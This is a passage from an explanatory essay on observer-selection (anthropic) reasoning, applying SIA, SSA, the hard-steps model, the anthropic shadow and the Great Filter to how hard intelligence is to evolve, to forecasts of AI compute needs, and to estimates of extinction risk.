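Suppose you initially think the two rates, one in ten and one in 10^1000, are equally likely. If the number of planets with life is the same in either case, the higher rate produces 10^999 times as many civilizations. If the number of people in our situation rises in proportion, SIA makes the higher rate 10^999 times as probable. Practically no evidence from biology could reverse that. Shulman and Bostrom note that even if the other evidence favored extreme difficulty by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in SIA should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't that hard to evolve.

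SIA leans toward an intermediate difficulty, at which intelligence typically takes a few billion years to evolve and appears fairly often, rather than toward the easiest possible evolution. This is because SIA counts only people who could be us, and we live on a planet where intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear. If it usually took 100 million years, there would be more civilizations but fewer that arose as late as ours. The absence of visible aliens limits how common intelligence can be near us, though it could still be common if civilizations rarely spread.

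The simulation argument complicates this. If most people like us are simulated, as SIA suggests, the number of people like us depends mainly on how much computing power advanced civilizations control. SIA then gives reason to think intelligence evolves often enough for civilizations to claim most of the available resources, but little reason to think it evolves more often than that. Shulman and Bostrom add that SIA would also directly support the view that AI is feasible, since advanced AI would make large simulated populations easier to create.

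So SIA nearly establishes the evolutionary argument's crucial premise without any fossil evidence. This will satisfy people who already accept SIA, but to others it will look like the presumptuous philosopher's reasoning.

### SSA and the animals that are not our ancestors

Under SSA, with evolved civilizations as the reference class, our existence doesn't favor either rate, as long as both make it likely that somebody exists. That condition matters for a rate as low as one in 10^1000. The visible universe has around 10^24 stars, so if nothing lay beyond it, almost certainly nobody would exist at such a rate. Someone who accepts SSA can therefore take extreme difficulty seriously only if the universe is vastly larger than the part we can see, as many cosmologists think it is.

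SSA also lets us learn from features of Earth that our existence didn't require, such as intelligent animals outside our own line of descent. Our last common ancestor with the octopus lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools and deceive each other to protect their food stores. With no training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools, show some sense of number and pass the mirror test by recognizing their own reflections.

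Suppose the step from a wormlike nervous system to a brain like a crow's had a one in a million chance of happening in any given line, and a thousand lines had the opportunity. We would still find that it had happened in our own ancestors, because otherwise we would not exist. But the chance of finding it in even one other line would be about one in a thousand, and we have found it in several. These cases are therefore strong evidence against this part of the path being extremely hard.

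This evidence has gaps. All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and neurons may have been very hard to evolve. The ancestor may also have had some inconspicuous feature that made later brains possible. Eyes, for comparison, evolved separately in many lines of animals, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. A crow's brain might also work in a way that cannot scale up to human intelligence, much as a chess program can beat any person at chess but do nothing else.

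No other living species has reached our level of intelligence, but this is not good evidence that the last step was difficult. Humans have occupied the niche of the dominant tool user, and every other hominin species has died out. If the first species to reach this level usually prevents others from reaching it, most civilizations will be alone on their planet even if the step is easy.

Shulman concludes that one of three things is probably true: human-level intelligence is fairly easy to reach from a flatworm, there is a hard step between animals like crows or chimpanzees and people, or our distant ancestor had an unusually extensible type of brain, which we observe because planets without it have no observers. If the last is true, AI researchers might search for a long time for a design that scales, then make quick progress once they had one.

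### The hard-steps model

When intelligence appeared is a further clue. Brandon Carter noticed in 1983 that humans took about half of the Sun's stable lifetime to evolve. Biology has little to do with the physics of stars, so the time that evolution typically needs could have been thousands of times shorter or longer than the life of a star. It would be a coincidence if the two times were about equal.

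If intelligence typically evolved in much less time than a star allows, we should have appeared much earlier. For example, if it had a constant chance of arising, with an average wait of 100 million years, the probability of waiting more than 4.4 billion years would be e^−44, or less than one in 10^19. But if intelligence typically needs far more time than a star allows, it never evolves on nearly all planets, and the few where it does must do so before time runs out. Observers on those planets will find, as we do, that their evolution took a large part of the available time. Carter concluded that intelligent life is rare.

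He then proposed that intelligence depends on a small number of hard steps, each with an expected waiting time far longer than the planet stays habitable. Let T be the length of the habitable period, and let n steps occur in a fixed order, with average waiting times β₁ to βₙ. If every β is much greater than T, the probability that all the steps are complete by time t is approximately

tⁿ ÷ (n! × β₁ × β₂ × … × βₙ).

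The waiting times cancel, so among planets that succeed by time T, the fraction that had succeeded by time t is (t/T)ⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the completion time, n × t^(n−1)/Tⁿ. The average completion time is nT/(n + 1), which leaves an average of T/(n + 1) before the planet becomes uninhabitable. The earlier steps also occur at equal intervals of T/(n + 1) on average.

Robin Hanson explains the cancellation with a story about locks. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about successes. Without the time limit, the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In successful attempts, the two easy locks still open quickly, but the three hard ones all take about the same time. Even a lock that would otherwise take a million years would take only 0.2 or 0.3 of an hour. So once an evolutionary step is hard enough, we can't infer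 how hard it was from the time it took on Earth.

It contains some information about how many hard steps there were. In the table, T is 5.5 billion years, of which 4.4 billion have passed and 1.1 billion remain.

| Number of hard steps | Average time left (billion years) | Chance of at least 1.1 billion years left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 80% |
| 2 | 1.83 | 64% |
| 5 | 0.92 | 33% |
| 7 | 0.69 | 21% |
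| 12 | 0.42 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.00000002% |

Four or five hard steps best fit the date at which humans evolved, but only about twice as well as one step does. Carter first suggested one or two, when people thought Earth would stay habitable for another five billion years. After climate models lowered that estimate to about one billion, he raised the number of steps in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) could reverse that change. It notes that a longer future for life on Earth would imply fewer hard steps, but also that a single hard step can be improbable enough to make intelligence extremely rare.

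For AI, when the hard steps happened matters more than how many there were. If there were five, and the last was the arrival of human intelligence, the other four could have happened at any time in the previous 4.4 billion years. The chance that one of them happened in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is about half a percent. That period may therefore have included one extremely unlikely step, but probably not two. If the hard steps were the origin of life and of complex cells, AI researchers, who already have computers, can ignore them. In that case, Shulman warns, AI might go from the level of a mouse or chimpanzee to that of a person with little notice.

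The model can't detect every kind of luck, though. Suppose some type of nervous system always evolves quickly, but only one type in a billion can lead to human intelligence, and whichever comes first crowds out the rest. Observers would then arise only on planets where the right type came first, and because those planets develop at an ordinary pace, the timing wouldn't show how unlikely their observers were to evolve.

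### How rare, and why so late?

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, reverse Carter's reasoning by fixing the list of steps and estimating how long each would take on average. Their main list is the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence. For each step's average waiting time, they initially give equal probability to every order of magnitude from about the time a bacterium takes to divide up to 10^19 years. They then update on the dates in the fossil record and correct for the fact that we could only have observed a history in which every step happened.

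Before the update, there is an 18 percent probability that an Earth-like planet has more than a 1 in 100 chance of completing all four steps. After the update, that probability is 0.03 percent. The probability that the chance is more than 1 in 10^24 falls from 71 to 11 percent. On these numbers, we are probably the only civilization in the visible universe.

The fossil dates rule out fast steps, but they fit a wait of 10 billion years about as well as a wait of 10^19 years. The weight given to extremely slow values therefore depends on the prior. In a three-step version where no average wait can exceed 40 billion years, there is a 10 percent probability that the chance of success is above one in ten. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this limit is unreasonably low, since a step might need a rare combination of many separate changes. That is a fair reason to keep very long waits in the prior,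 but the resulting figures mostly reflect how plausible someone found such waits before seeing the dates. Brewer and colleagues, using full indexical conditioning, find that our late arrival is only weak evidence that intelligence develops slowly once life exists.

SIA reverses the result. If we weight each set of waiting times by the chance that it produces intelligent life, the extremely slow ones get almost no weight. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept this but do not adopt SIA, because of its other counterintuitive results.

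Mills, Macalady and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps (*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, 2024). Carter could think of no reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed, so he rejected the idea that intelligence normally evolves quickly. Earth scientists can think of several reasons, including a lack of oxygen. People can't live permanently with less than about 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen, and the atmosphere has reliably had that much for only about 400 million years, the last 9 percent of Earth's history. Open fires need still more. If intelligence takes 200 million years on average to evolve once there is enough oxygen, a wait of at least 400 million years has a probability of 14 percent, so it would not be remarkable.

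They also question the usual sign of a hard step, that it happened only once. Other lines may have made the same advance and died out without leaving a trace. Plants and algae capture sunlight with structures that descend from bacteria their ancestors absorbed over a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, until they found an amoeba whose ancestors had done much the same 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody would recognize the event in fossils. In other cases, the first species to make an advance may have taken the available space and kept competitors from repeating it, or changed the environment so that no other species could. The first organisms to produce oxygen, for example, destroyed the oxygen-free conditions in which life had begun.

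Mills and colleagues say they have not disproved the hard-steps model. The five most popular candidates, from the origin of life to *Homo sapiens*, are on average 0.84 billion years apart, close to the 0.92 billion that the model predicts for five steps. But the actual gaps are more regular than chance would normally make them, so the match may be partly due to how people chose the candidates. Their alternative also requires oxygen to build up reliably on planets like ours. If that buildup was a lucky accident, it was itself a hard step, though a geological one.

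Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested part of this idea by assuming that the last two steps could begin only once there was enough oxygen, and the final one only after vertebrates had moved onto land. This made fast evolution more plausible, but under their broad prior, over 60 percent of the probability was still on chances below one in 10^12. That percentage again depends on the prior, so the result doesn't refute Mills and colleagues, but it shows that an explanation for the delay is not by itself evidence that the steps were easy.

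Much of this disagreement matters less for AI than for the search for alien life. A planet may fail to produce a civilization because cells are too improbable or because oxygen builds up too slowly, but neither obstacle makes AI harder to build. A hard step in the evolution of brains should concern AI forecasters more. The evidence from crows and octopuses helps address this concern, because in the model of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, a second independent instance of a step rules out extremely long average waits for it.

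### The cost of replaying evolution

The recipe version of the argument needs an estimate of how much computing it would take to simulate evolution. Shulman and Bostrom start with 10^19 insects, give each the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, and multiply by ten to allow for all other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons. Simulating one neuron takes between about 1 and 10^10 operations per second, depending on the level of detail. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the simulation would have to run a billion times faster than real time.

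They estimate 10^31 to 10^44 operations a second, sustained for a year, or between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 operations in total. However, their published inputs give 10^34 operations a second at the low end. The fastest supercomputer of 2012 performed 10^16 a second. Ordinary computers were then improving tenfold every 6.7 years, and at that rate it would have taken about a century to reach the bottom of the range.

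Engineers could produce intelligence much more efficiently than a faithful replay of evolution would. Most natural selection acted on traits such as resistance to parasites, and mutations that had always been fatal kept recurring. Selection also favored greater intelligence only when its benefit outweighed the extra food a larger brain required. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such waste could reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude for all anyone knows. But they leave out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings, which could be enormous if the simulated world had to be realistic.

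The selection effect also matters here because the estimate covers evolution on only one planet. If suitable brains are so rare that only one planet in a billion evolves intelligence, a programmer would have to expect to replay evolution about a billion times. If the odds are one in 10^1000, replaying evolution is useless as a way to build AI.

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra used a figure of this kind in a draft report on when AI might transform the world. According to Epoch AI's summary, she treated computing power as the key bottleneck. She estimated how many operations it would take to train a transformative AI with 2020 methods, then asked when somebody would be able to afford them. According to Ahuja and Schmidt's 2023 review of this part of the report, she used six biological comparisons. One of them, the evolution anchor, is the total computation that all animals performed during evolution,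 with a central estimate of about 10^41 operations. She expected better algorithms to halve this requirement roughly every two years, down to about 10^36. The anchor served as a rough upper limit, for the case in which researchers find nothing much better than evolution's method.

Together, the six comparisons gave a forecast centered on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits the report with predicting the current boom but says this date no longer looks plausible. By early 2026, forecasts based on computing power had moved to the 2030s, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026).

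### What actual training runs have needed

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, with fewer than 10^26 operations each. This total covers the whole training run, so it should be compared with Cotra's 10^41, which is 10^15 times larger. Even the lowest total from Shulman and Bostrom's range is about three trillion times larger than 10^26.

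The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. A commenter there adds that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's strongest models having used more, and guesses that one of them used about 3 × 10^26. A factor of three makes no difference at this scale.

Other differences between the two numbers matter more. Evolution's total covers the whole search, including failures, while the training figure leaves out the decades of experiments that came before the final run, by researchers whose brains are products of evolution. Counting every AI experiment ever run would narrow the gap, but even if the total came to a million times the final run, which seems generous, it would still be a billion times smaller than the evolution anchor. Current models also can't do everything that people can, so 10^26 operations may not be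 enough for AGI.

The largest difference is that these models first learn to predict text, nearly all of which people wrote. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) treats symbolic language and the genetic code as the two great bottlenecks in the history of life. If language was the improbable step, AI researchers avoided it by training models on language that already existed. The low cost of training Claude is therefore weak evidence about how easily intelligence evolves on other planets, but much better evidence about how hard AI is for us, since we have the text.

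### What remains of the argument

The human brain shows that a physical system of modest size can have human-level intelligence. No selection effect weakens that conclusion, because one example proves that something is possible, however lucky the example was. But Moravec and Chalmers wanted to show that AI would arrive before long, which required the further premise that intelligence is easy for evolution to produce. SIA makes this premise more certain than seems reasonable. Under SSA, the premise has only partial support, mostly from animals whose intelligence evolved independently of ours.

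The recipe version now matters very little, because researchers have made great progress without replaying evolution, which is still as far out of reach as Shulman and Bostrom thought. The evolution anchor can still be correct as an upper limit, but it is 10^15 times higher than the compute used to train leading models, so it barely constrains forecasts.

Progress in AI also answers part of the selection objection. We would exist whether or not AI research had succeeded, just as we would exist whether or not sonar had evolved, so the successes of AI research count in full as evidence under SSA. Suppose you initially gave a 50 percent probability to the hypothesis that workable designs for intelligence are too rare for engineers to find, and you think today's models would be a hundred times less likely if it were true. The hypothesis's probability would then fall to about 1 percent, and neither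 SSA nor SIA gives you a reason to discount the evidence.

Observer selection could hide the most difficulty in abilities that evolved only in our own line, most clearly language and advanced mathematics, which are among the things current models do best. Memory, tool use and learning from experience evolved in several lines of animals, so they are unlikely to have depended on an extraordinary accident after the first nervous systems appeared. If an ability that AI still lacks turns out to be extremely hard to build, it will probably be one that all these animals inherited from their wormlike ancestor.

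## What past survival shows about extinction risk

The selection effect that may hide how hard it was for intelligence to evolve may also hide how dangerous the world is. A catastrophe that wiped out our ancestors would have left nobody to find its traces. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007) notes that we can't expect to find evidence of a huge catastrophe in the recent past, even though we can expect one in the future.

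In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that people who estimate risks from past frequencies will set them too low, because the record can't include catastrophes that would have kept those people from existing. The title refers to this gap. For example, geologists could never find the crater of a 100-kilometer asteroid that hit Earth in the last million years, however common such asteroids were. The bias is worst for dangers such as supervolcanoes, where most of the evidence comes from Earth's own rocks. It hardly affects estimates of the risk from a passing star, which astronomers can make by looking at other stars.

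### The one-eruption model

Suppose a supervolcano has a probability P of erupting during some period, and that humans survive an eruption with probability Q. Let P be 0.5 and Q be 0.1, and imagine 200 planets like Earth. On 100 of them nothing erupts and everyone lives. On the other 100 there is an eruption, and people survive on only ten. People therefore remain on 110 planets, and on ten of these, or about 9 percent, they find an eruption in their past. The general formula is

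PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ).

The numerator is the probability that an eruption occurs and people survive it, and the denominator is the total probability that people survive, whether or not one occurs. The true probability of an eruption, 50 percent, is 5.5 times the 9 percent that survivors would infer from their past. This ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in historical estimates for events that would certainly have killed everyone.

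### Survival is evidence too

Their arithmetic is correct, but it shows what survivors will find in the record if P is already known. Someone estimating a risk knows the record and wants to find P. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this person must also count survival itself as evidence that catastrophes are rare, and that this evidence cancels the selection effect.

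Suppose people have lived through 11 periods with one eruption, and they know that Q, the chance of surviving an eruption, is 0.1. They compare two values of P, the chance of an eruption in each period: 1/2 and the observed frequency of 1/11. Among planets that survive all 11 periods, a record of exactly one eruption is about four times as likely if P is 1/2, an effect called the anthropic shadow. But a planet is about 280 times as likely to survive all 11 periods if P is 1/11. Together, the two facts favor 1/11 by about 72 to 1, exactly the same ratio as if we were comparing those two chances of heads for a coin that landed heads once in 11 tosses.

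The same cancellation occurs in a second model from *Anthropic Shadow*, though its authors don't point this out. Each of N periods has a chance α of a disaster, and each disaster has a chance β of killing everyone. The probability of surviving with k disasters on record is proportional to

α^k × (1 − α)^(N−k) × (1 − β)^k.

Since β appears only in its own factor, it doesn't affect the estimate of α. If all values of α and β start out equally likely, people who find two disasters in four periods should expect a disaster in half of all future periods, the same as the observed frequency.

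Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who studies Earth's eruptions and would have existed whatever happened on Earth. There is no anthropic shadow for her, so she can take the record at face value. Her contemporary Jack, on Earth, knows everything she knows about volcanoes. They differ only in knowing which of the two they are, and it is hard to see what that could reveal about eruptions.

Crisford's *Against Anthropic Shadow* argues that people can learn about a risk from having survived it. Some people doubt this because survivors could never have observed the alternative. The paper uses a game of Russian roulette in which a player picks at random between a gun that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000, then pulls the trigger and lives. If the player had learned nothing from surviving, they would not mind switching guns for a second round. But a player who always keeps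 the same gun has about a 50 percent chance of surviving both rounds, while one who always switches has about a 0.1 percent chance. A commenter who had defended the anthropic shadow conceded that it was incoherent to ignore the possibility of death when learning but not when acting.

### When a shadow remains

The cancellation holds under both SSA and SIA, at least in the simplest case. In *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, Jessica Taylor supposes that the Cold War had either a 99 percent or a 10 percent chance of causing extinction, and that the two are equally likely at first. She also assumes that if humanity survives, as many people live after the Cold War as before it. Survival is 90 times as likely if the risk was 10 percent, so both rules lower the probability that it was 99 percent from 50 percent to 1.1 percent.

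The rules can give different results when many inhabited planets each face the same level of risk. Of 100 planets, one survives if the risk is 99 percent and 90 survive if it is 10 percent. The table shows the probability that a survivor should assign to the higher risk.

| Rule | One planet | 100 planets |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, counting everyone | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| SSA, counting only people who live after the danger | 1.1% | 50% |
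| SIA | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The 50 percent figure reflects a full anthropic shadow, in which survival is no evidence for either hypothesis. With 100 planets, there are survivors somewhere under either hypothesis, and the narrow reference class includes only survivors. The smaller shift, to 2.0 percent, comes from the doomsday argument, because more people exist in total when the risk is low.

Crisford objects that the narrow class is arbitrary and hard to define outside a toy model. It could include everyone who lives 4.5 billion years after their planet formed, or everyone who lives 100,000 years after their species acquired language. Ćirković and colleagues don't argue for any such class.

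Even with the narrow class, the shadow disappears if the danger varies from planet to planet. Suppose 50 of the 100 planets have a 99 percent risk and the other 50 have a 10 percent risk. On average, 0.5 planets survive from the first group and 45 from the second, so a survivor is again 90 times as likely to live on a safer planet. A shadow could therefore hide a danger that is the same everywhere, such as one due to a law of physics or perhaps to the basic difficulty of controlling advanced AI, but not one that is specific to a planet, such as the recklessness of its generals.

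In a forum discussion of *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Scott Alexander asks how Thomas's view fits with the standard explanation of why we live on one of the rare habitable planets. The reply is that our long survival is evidence only about Earth, so we can be confident that Earth is unusually safe but still be unsure how many other planets are.

### Two bounds on natural extinction

Before this criticism appeared, two groups had looked for bounds on natural risk that would hold despite the selection effect. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, considered events that would permanently sterilize a planet. Their hardest case is vacuum decay, in which space would change to a lower-energy state and the change would spread at the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. Nobody could see it coming, so seeing other planets and stars intact is no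 reassurance.

Tegmark and Bostrom's method uses Earth's formation date. If vacuum decay destroys a typical region of space after τ years, the fraction of regions that last until time t is e^(−t/τ). They multiplied this fraction by an existing estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time. When τ is short, nearly all observers live on planets that formed early. Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. The chance that a random observer's planet formed that late is less than 5 percent if τ is below 2.5 billion years, and less than 0.1 percent if τ is below 1.1 billion. They conclude that such catastrophes happen less than about once in a billion years.

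Adrian Kent replies in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that a planet's formation date is usually no evidence about these risks. An asteroid can't destroy a planet that doesn't exist yet, so planets that formed late are as likely to survive any given length of time as those that formed early. This seems right for asteroids and most of the other dangers on Tegmark and Bostrom's list. Vacuum decay is an exception, because it would also stop new planets from forming.

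In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use how long humans have existed to limit how high the extinction rate could be. If the yearly extinction rate is μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has survived at least 200,000 years. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be one in a million, so they consider higher rates almost impossible. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be 10 percent. If they instead use the two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared, a 10 percent chance of survival corresponds to a rate of 1 in 870,000.

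They then ask what happens if a species needs time to become able to study its own past. If gaining that ability depends on a single chance event, the bounds change by less than a factor of two, however unlikely the event is. If the extinction rate were high, the few species that succeeded would have done so quickly, so they would look back on a short history, unlike our long one.

The result is different if the process always takes a fixed time of nearly 200,000 years. Every species that can study its past will then find a long history, so in Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' analysis, the length of that history is almost no evidence about the species' extinction risk. They think such a rigid timetable is implausible. Some Africans made art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behavior became widespread in Europe.

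Thomas thinks neither group needed a correction. Both treat the existence of observers as background knowledge and ask what some further fact adds, but the existence of observers is itself evidence of safety. When he counts that evidence, the fixed timetable no longer weakens the bound from human survival. For vacuum decay, he can use the whole 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang, which raises the 95 percent limit on τ from 2.5 to about 4.5 billion years.

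We can also check the bounds against species that didn't have to survive for us to exist. The Toba supervolcano erupted in Sumatra 74,000 years ago, and Ćirković and colleagues mention that it may have left only about 1,000 people alive. If we had survived by extraordinary luck, we would expect worse damage among our relatives. But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report that most great apes show no collapse in numbers at that time. Typical extinction rates for mammals are also well within the bounds.

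### Why the bounds say little about AI

A natural extinction risk of 1 in 14,000 a year amounts to about 0.7 percent per century, and a risk of 1 in 870,000 a year amounts to about 0.01 percent. Ord's estimate of a one in six existential risk this century is therefore almost entirely about dangers people create. Our ancestors survived for 200,000 years without nuclear weapons or AI, so their survival is no evidence that either is safe. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues limit their bounds to risks that have stayed constant or fallen.

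They also give an example of how far the risk from a new technology could exceed the bounds. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If only one in a thousand nuclear wars caused extinction, the extinction risk in 1962 alone would have been more than four times their most cautious yearly bound.

Particle accelerators are a rare case where the natural record helps us assess the risk of a new technology, because cosmic rays constantly produce similar or more violent collisions. Advanced AI has no comparable natural precedent. Tegmark and Bostrom's list of cosmic dangers includes hostile robots that colonize space, but a low rate of attack by alien machines would not show that machines built by humans are safe.

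Our survival since people began building AI is in principle evidence that AI's extinction risk is low, but so far it is weak evidence. If AI had a 5 percent chance of causing extinction every year, we would still have about a 60 percent chance of surviving ten years. And if the danger begins only once AI reaches some level of ability, surviving the years before that is no evidence about that danger.

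### Nuclear near misses

One might expect humanity to cope with AI because it coped with nuclear weapons. A common reply is that we would find ourselves in a surviving world however bad the odds had been. But a nuclear war probably wouldn't kill everyone. *Extinction of the human species* notes that a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually all humans across a wide range of environments. If humanity would survive 999 out of 1,000 nuclear wars, and a war had a 50 percent chance of happening, even Ćirković and colleagues' formula multiplies the estimated chance of war by only 1.0005. If a war would have halved the number of people alive today and we weight each outcome by its population, the factor is still only 1.5.

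Near misses complicate the inference from past survival to future risk because they show both that crises are common and that people can get through them. The second model represents this with α, the chance of a near miss in a given year, and β, the chance that a near miss becomes a war. After 80 years without a nuclear war, the estimated risk of war next year is about 0.6 percent if there were no near misses, 1.1 percent if there were ten, and 1.2 percent if there were 30. A few near misses should therefore worry us, but more of them add little to the estimate unless we learn how each one ended.

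A commenter on Taylor's post suggests investigating how much our survival depended on luck. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of American missiles was false. Historians might find that many officers would have done the same and that there were further safeguards, or that the outcome depended entirely on who was on duty. *Anthropically Blind* gives a reason to expect the first finding, because the less luck survival takes, the more survivors there are. That expectation is only a starting point, since the archives could still show that we were lucky. We could learn from them how human institutions behave under pressure, which matters for AI policy, but not whether an AI system will do what its developers intend.

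### Should we expect lucky delays to AI?

Some writers apply the anthropic shadow to the future. They argue that if advanced AI is deadly, most survivors will be in worlds that happened to delay it, so we should expect to see such delays. *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* predicts "increasingly weird and unlikely events". In *Quantum Immortality*, Miller and Turchin call this idea a "future anthropic shadow" and discuss chip shortages and a war over Taiwan, where many advanced chips are made.

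Miller and Turchin base their argument on quantum immortality, the belief that every physical possibility happens in some branch of reality and that you will always find yourself in a branch where you survive. In their thought experiment, you guess the tenth digit of pi and go to sleep. Someone then tosses seven coins and kills you unless your guess was right or all seven land heads. If you wake up, ordinary reasoning makes you about 93 percent sure that you guessed correctly. If you were certain of waking up, you could apparently be that confident before going to sleep, which is absurd. To avoid this problem, they consider supposing that survival makes lucky coin tosses more likely, and they treat delays to AI in the same way.

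The problem doesn't arise without quantum immortality. Before you go to sleep, you have a 10 percent chance of being right and about an 11 percent chance of waking up.

Delays to AI can be analyzed in the same way. Suppose AI is deadly, and a long delay has a 10 percent chance of happening and would raise humanity's chance of survival from 10 to 50 percent. Then 36 percent of the worlds that survive had a delay, and historians in those worlds would be right to notice an unusual amount of luck. But people living before the danger, as we do, exist whether or not humanity later survives, so only 10 percent of them see a delay.

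SIA gives the same 10 percent. SSA, with all humans in the reference class, makes a delay less likely, because a long future would make us unusually early. If survival means 1,000 times as many people in total, the figure falls to about 6 percent. To get 36 percent, we would have to favor histories with many future people and then ignore that we live near the beginning. Turchin proposes something like this, but he and Miller admit they haven't shown that the effect exists.

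Quantum immortality might not predict delays in AI development even if it were true. *Quantum Immortality and AI Risk* points out that quantum immortality guarantees only the observer's survival, so the observer might instead see AI kill nearly everyone else, or might be kept alive as a hostage. The recent record also doesn't look like a series of lucky delays, given how fast AI has been improving.

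If a war or a chip shortage slows AI down, forecasters should expect AGI later. The delay is not evidence that AI is deadly, because wars and chip shortages are equally likely whether or not it is.

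## The empty sky, the Great Filter and AI

We could learn much more about the dangers of AI from the fate of older civilizations that built it than from our own survival so far. Our only evidence about such civilizations is that astronomers have never found one, and Robin Hanson used that absence to argue about our future.

### Hanson's Great Filter

In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) notes that life on Earth moves into any niche it can use, and that a few willing individuals are enough to settle new territory even if all the others stay at home. Hanson expects our descendants to have at least a small chance of spreading between the stars within a million years, which is a short time for a galaxy. Colonists would leave visible traces, perhaps by taking stars apart or surrounding them with solar collectors. Yet simple physical processes without life seem to explain everything astronomers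 see, from our asteroid belt to other galaxies.

So none of the billion trillion or so stars in our past universe seems to have produced a civilization that spread this way. Hanson concluded that something, which he called the Great Filter, makes it extremely unlikely for dead matter to give rise to lasting, expanding life. His list of steps begins with a suitable star system, continues through self-copying molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sex, multicellular life, big-brained tool users and our present stage, and ends with colonization. At least one of these steps must be much harder than it looks.

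Our prospects depend on which step is the improbable one. If life almost never begins, we have already passed the obstacle. If every step up to ours is easy, almost every civilization at our stage fails to expand, and we should expect to fail too. Hanson therefore thinks that finding life elsewhere would probably be bad news. Cells that arose independently on Mars would suggest that the early steps are easy, so more of the filter would lie in the later ones. A radio signal from a civilization like ours would be worse news, because it would suggest that the steps up to our stage are easy too.

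A late filter doesn't have to be a catastrophe, since travel between stars may be harder than we think. But any explanation has to work for nearly every civilization. If one world in a million escaped nuclear war and ecological collapse, most of the filter would still need explaining. Hanson guessed that most of it lies in biology. He counted about nine hard evolutionary steps, and added the need for a suitable planet and the risk that we destroy ourselves. These 11 obstacles would be enough to explain the filter if the chance of passing each averaged one in a hundred, because the chance of passing all of them would then be about one in 10^22.

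### How surprising is an empty sky?

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the large number of civilizations we might expect and the absence of any sign of them. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked "Where are they?" in 1950. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that the conflict comes from treating guesses as facts. Astronomers usually estimate the number of civilizations in our galaxy with the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which stars form by the fraction with planets, the fraction of suitable planets with life, and so on, ending with how long a detectable civilization lasts. Most people use a single number for each factor.

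In a toy example, the chance of a civilization at each star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. If you use the middle value of 0.1 for all nine, one star in a billion has a civilization, a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilizations, and the chance of an empty galaxy is about 4 × 10^−44. If you instead draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21 percent of the time, because several factors are sometimes small at once.

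For the real equation, Sandberg and colleagues represent their uncertainty about the origin of life with a distribution whose standard deviation is 50 orders of magnitude. The average number of civilizations in the galaxy is then 27 million, but the median is 0.32. Before considering evidence from the sky, there is a 52 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. The failure to find anyone raises the first figure to between 53 and 99.6 percent and the second to between 39 and 85 percent. Radio searches of nearby stars hardly change the figures, but the absence of any settlement changes them a lot.

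This weakens the argument for a late filter. Suppose you start with a 30 percent probability that civilizations are common and some of them expand, 10 percent that they are common but none expand, and 60 percent that they are rare. The empty sky rules out the first possibility. The probability that civilizations are common but none expand then rises only from 10 to 14 percent, while the probability that they are rare rises from 60 to 86 percent. In the full model, the median fraction of planets with life falls by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, but the median lifetime of a civilization falls by a factor of 2 at most. Sandberg and colleagues call the silence "only very weak evidence" that we will soon go extinct.

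They add that this would change if our uncertainty about the past steps spanned less than seven orders of magnitude, or if the chance of a civilization becoming detectable were radically uncertain. They let that chance vary only from 1 in 100 to 1. Anyone who takes seriously the idea that AI stops all but one civilization in a trillion needs a much wider range, and should treat the silence as stronger evidence of danger ahead.

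### Grace's three worlds

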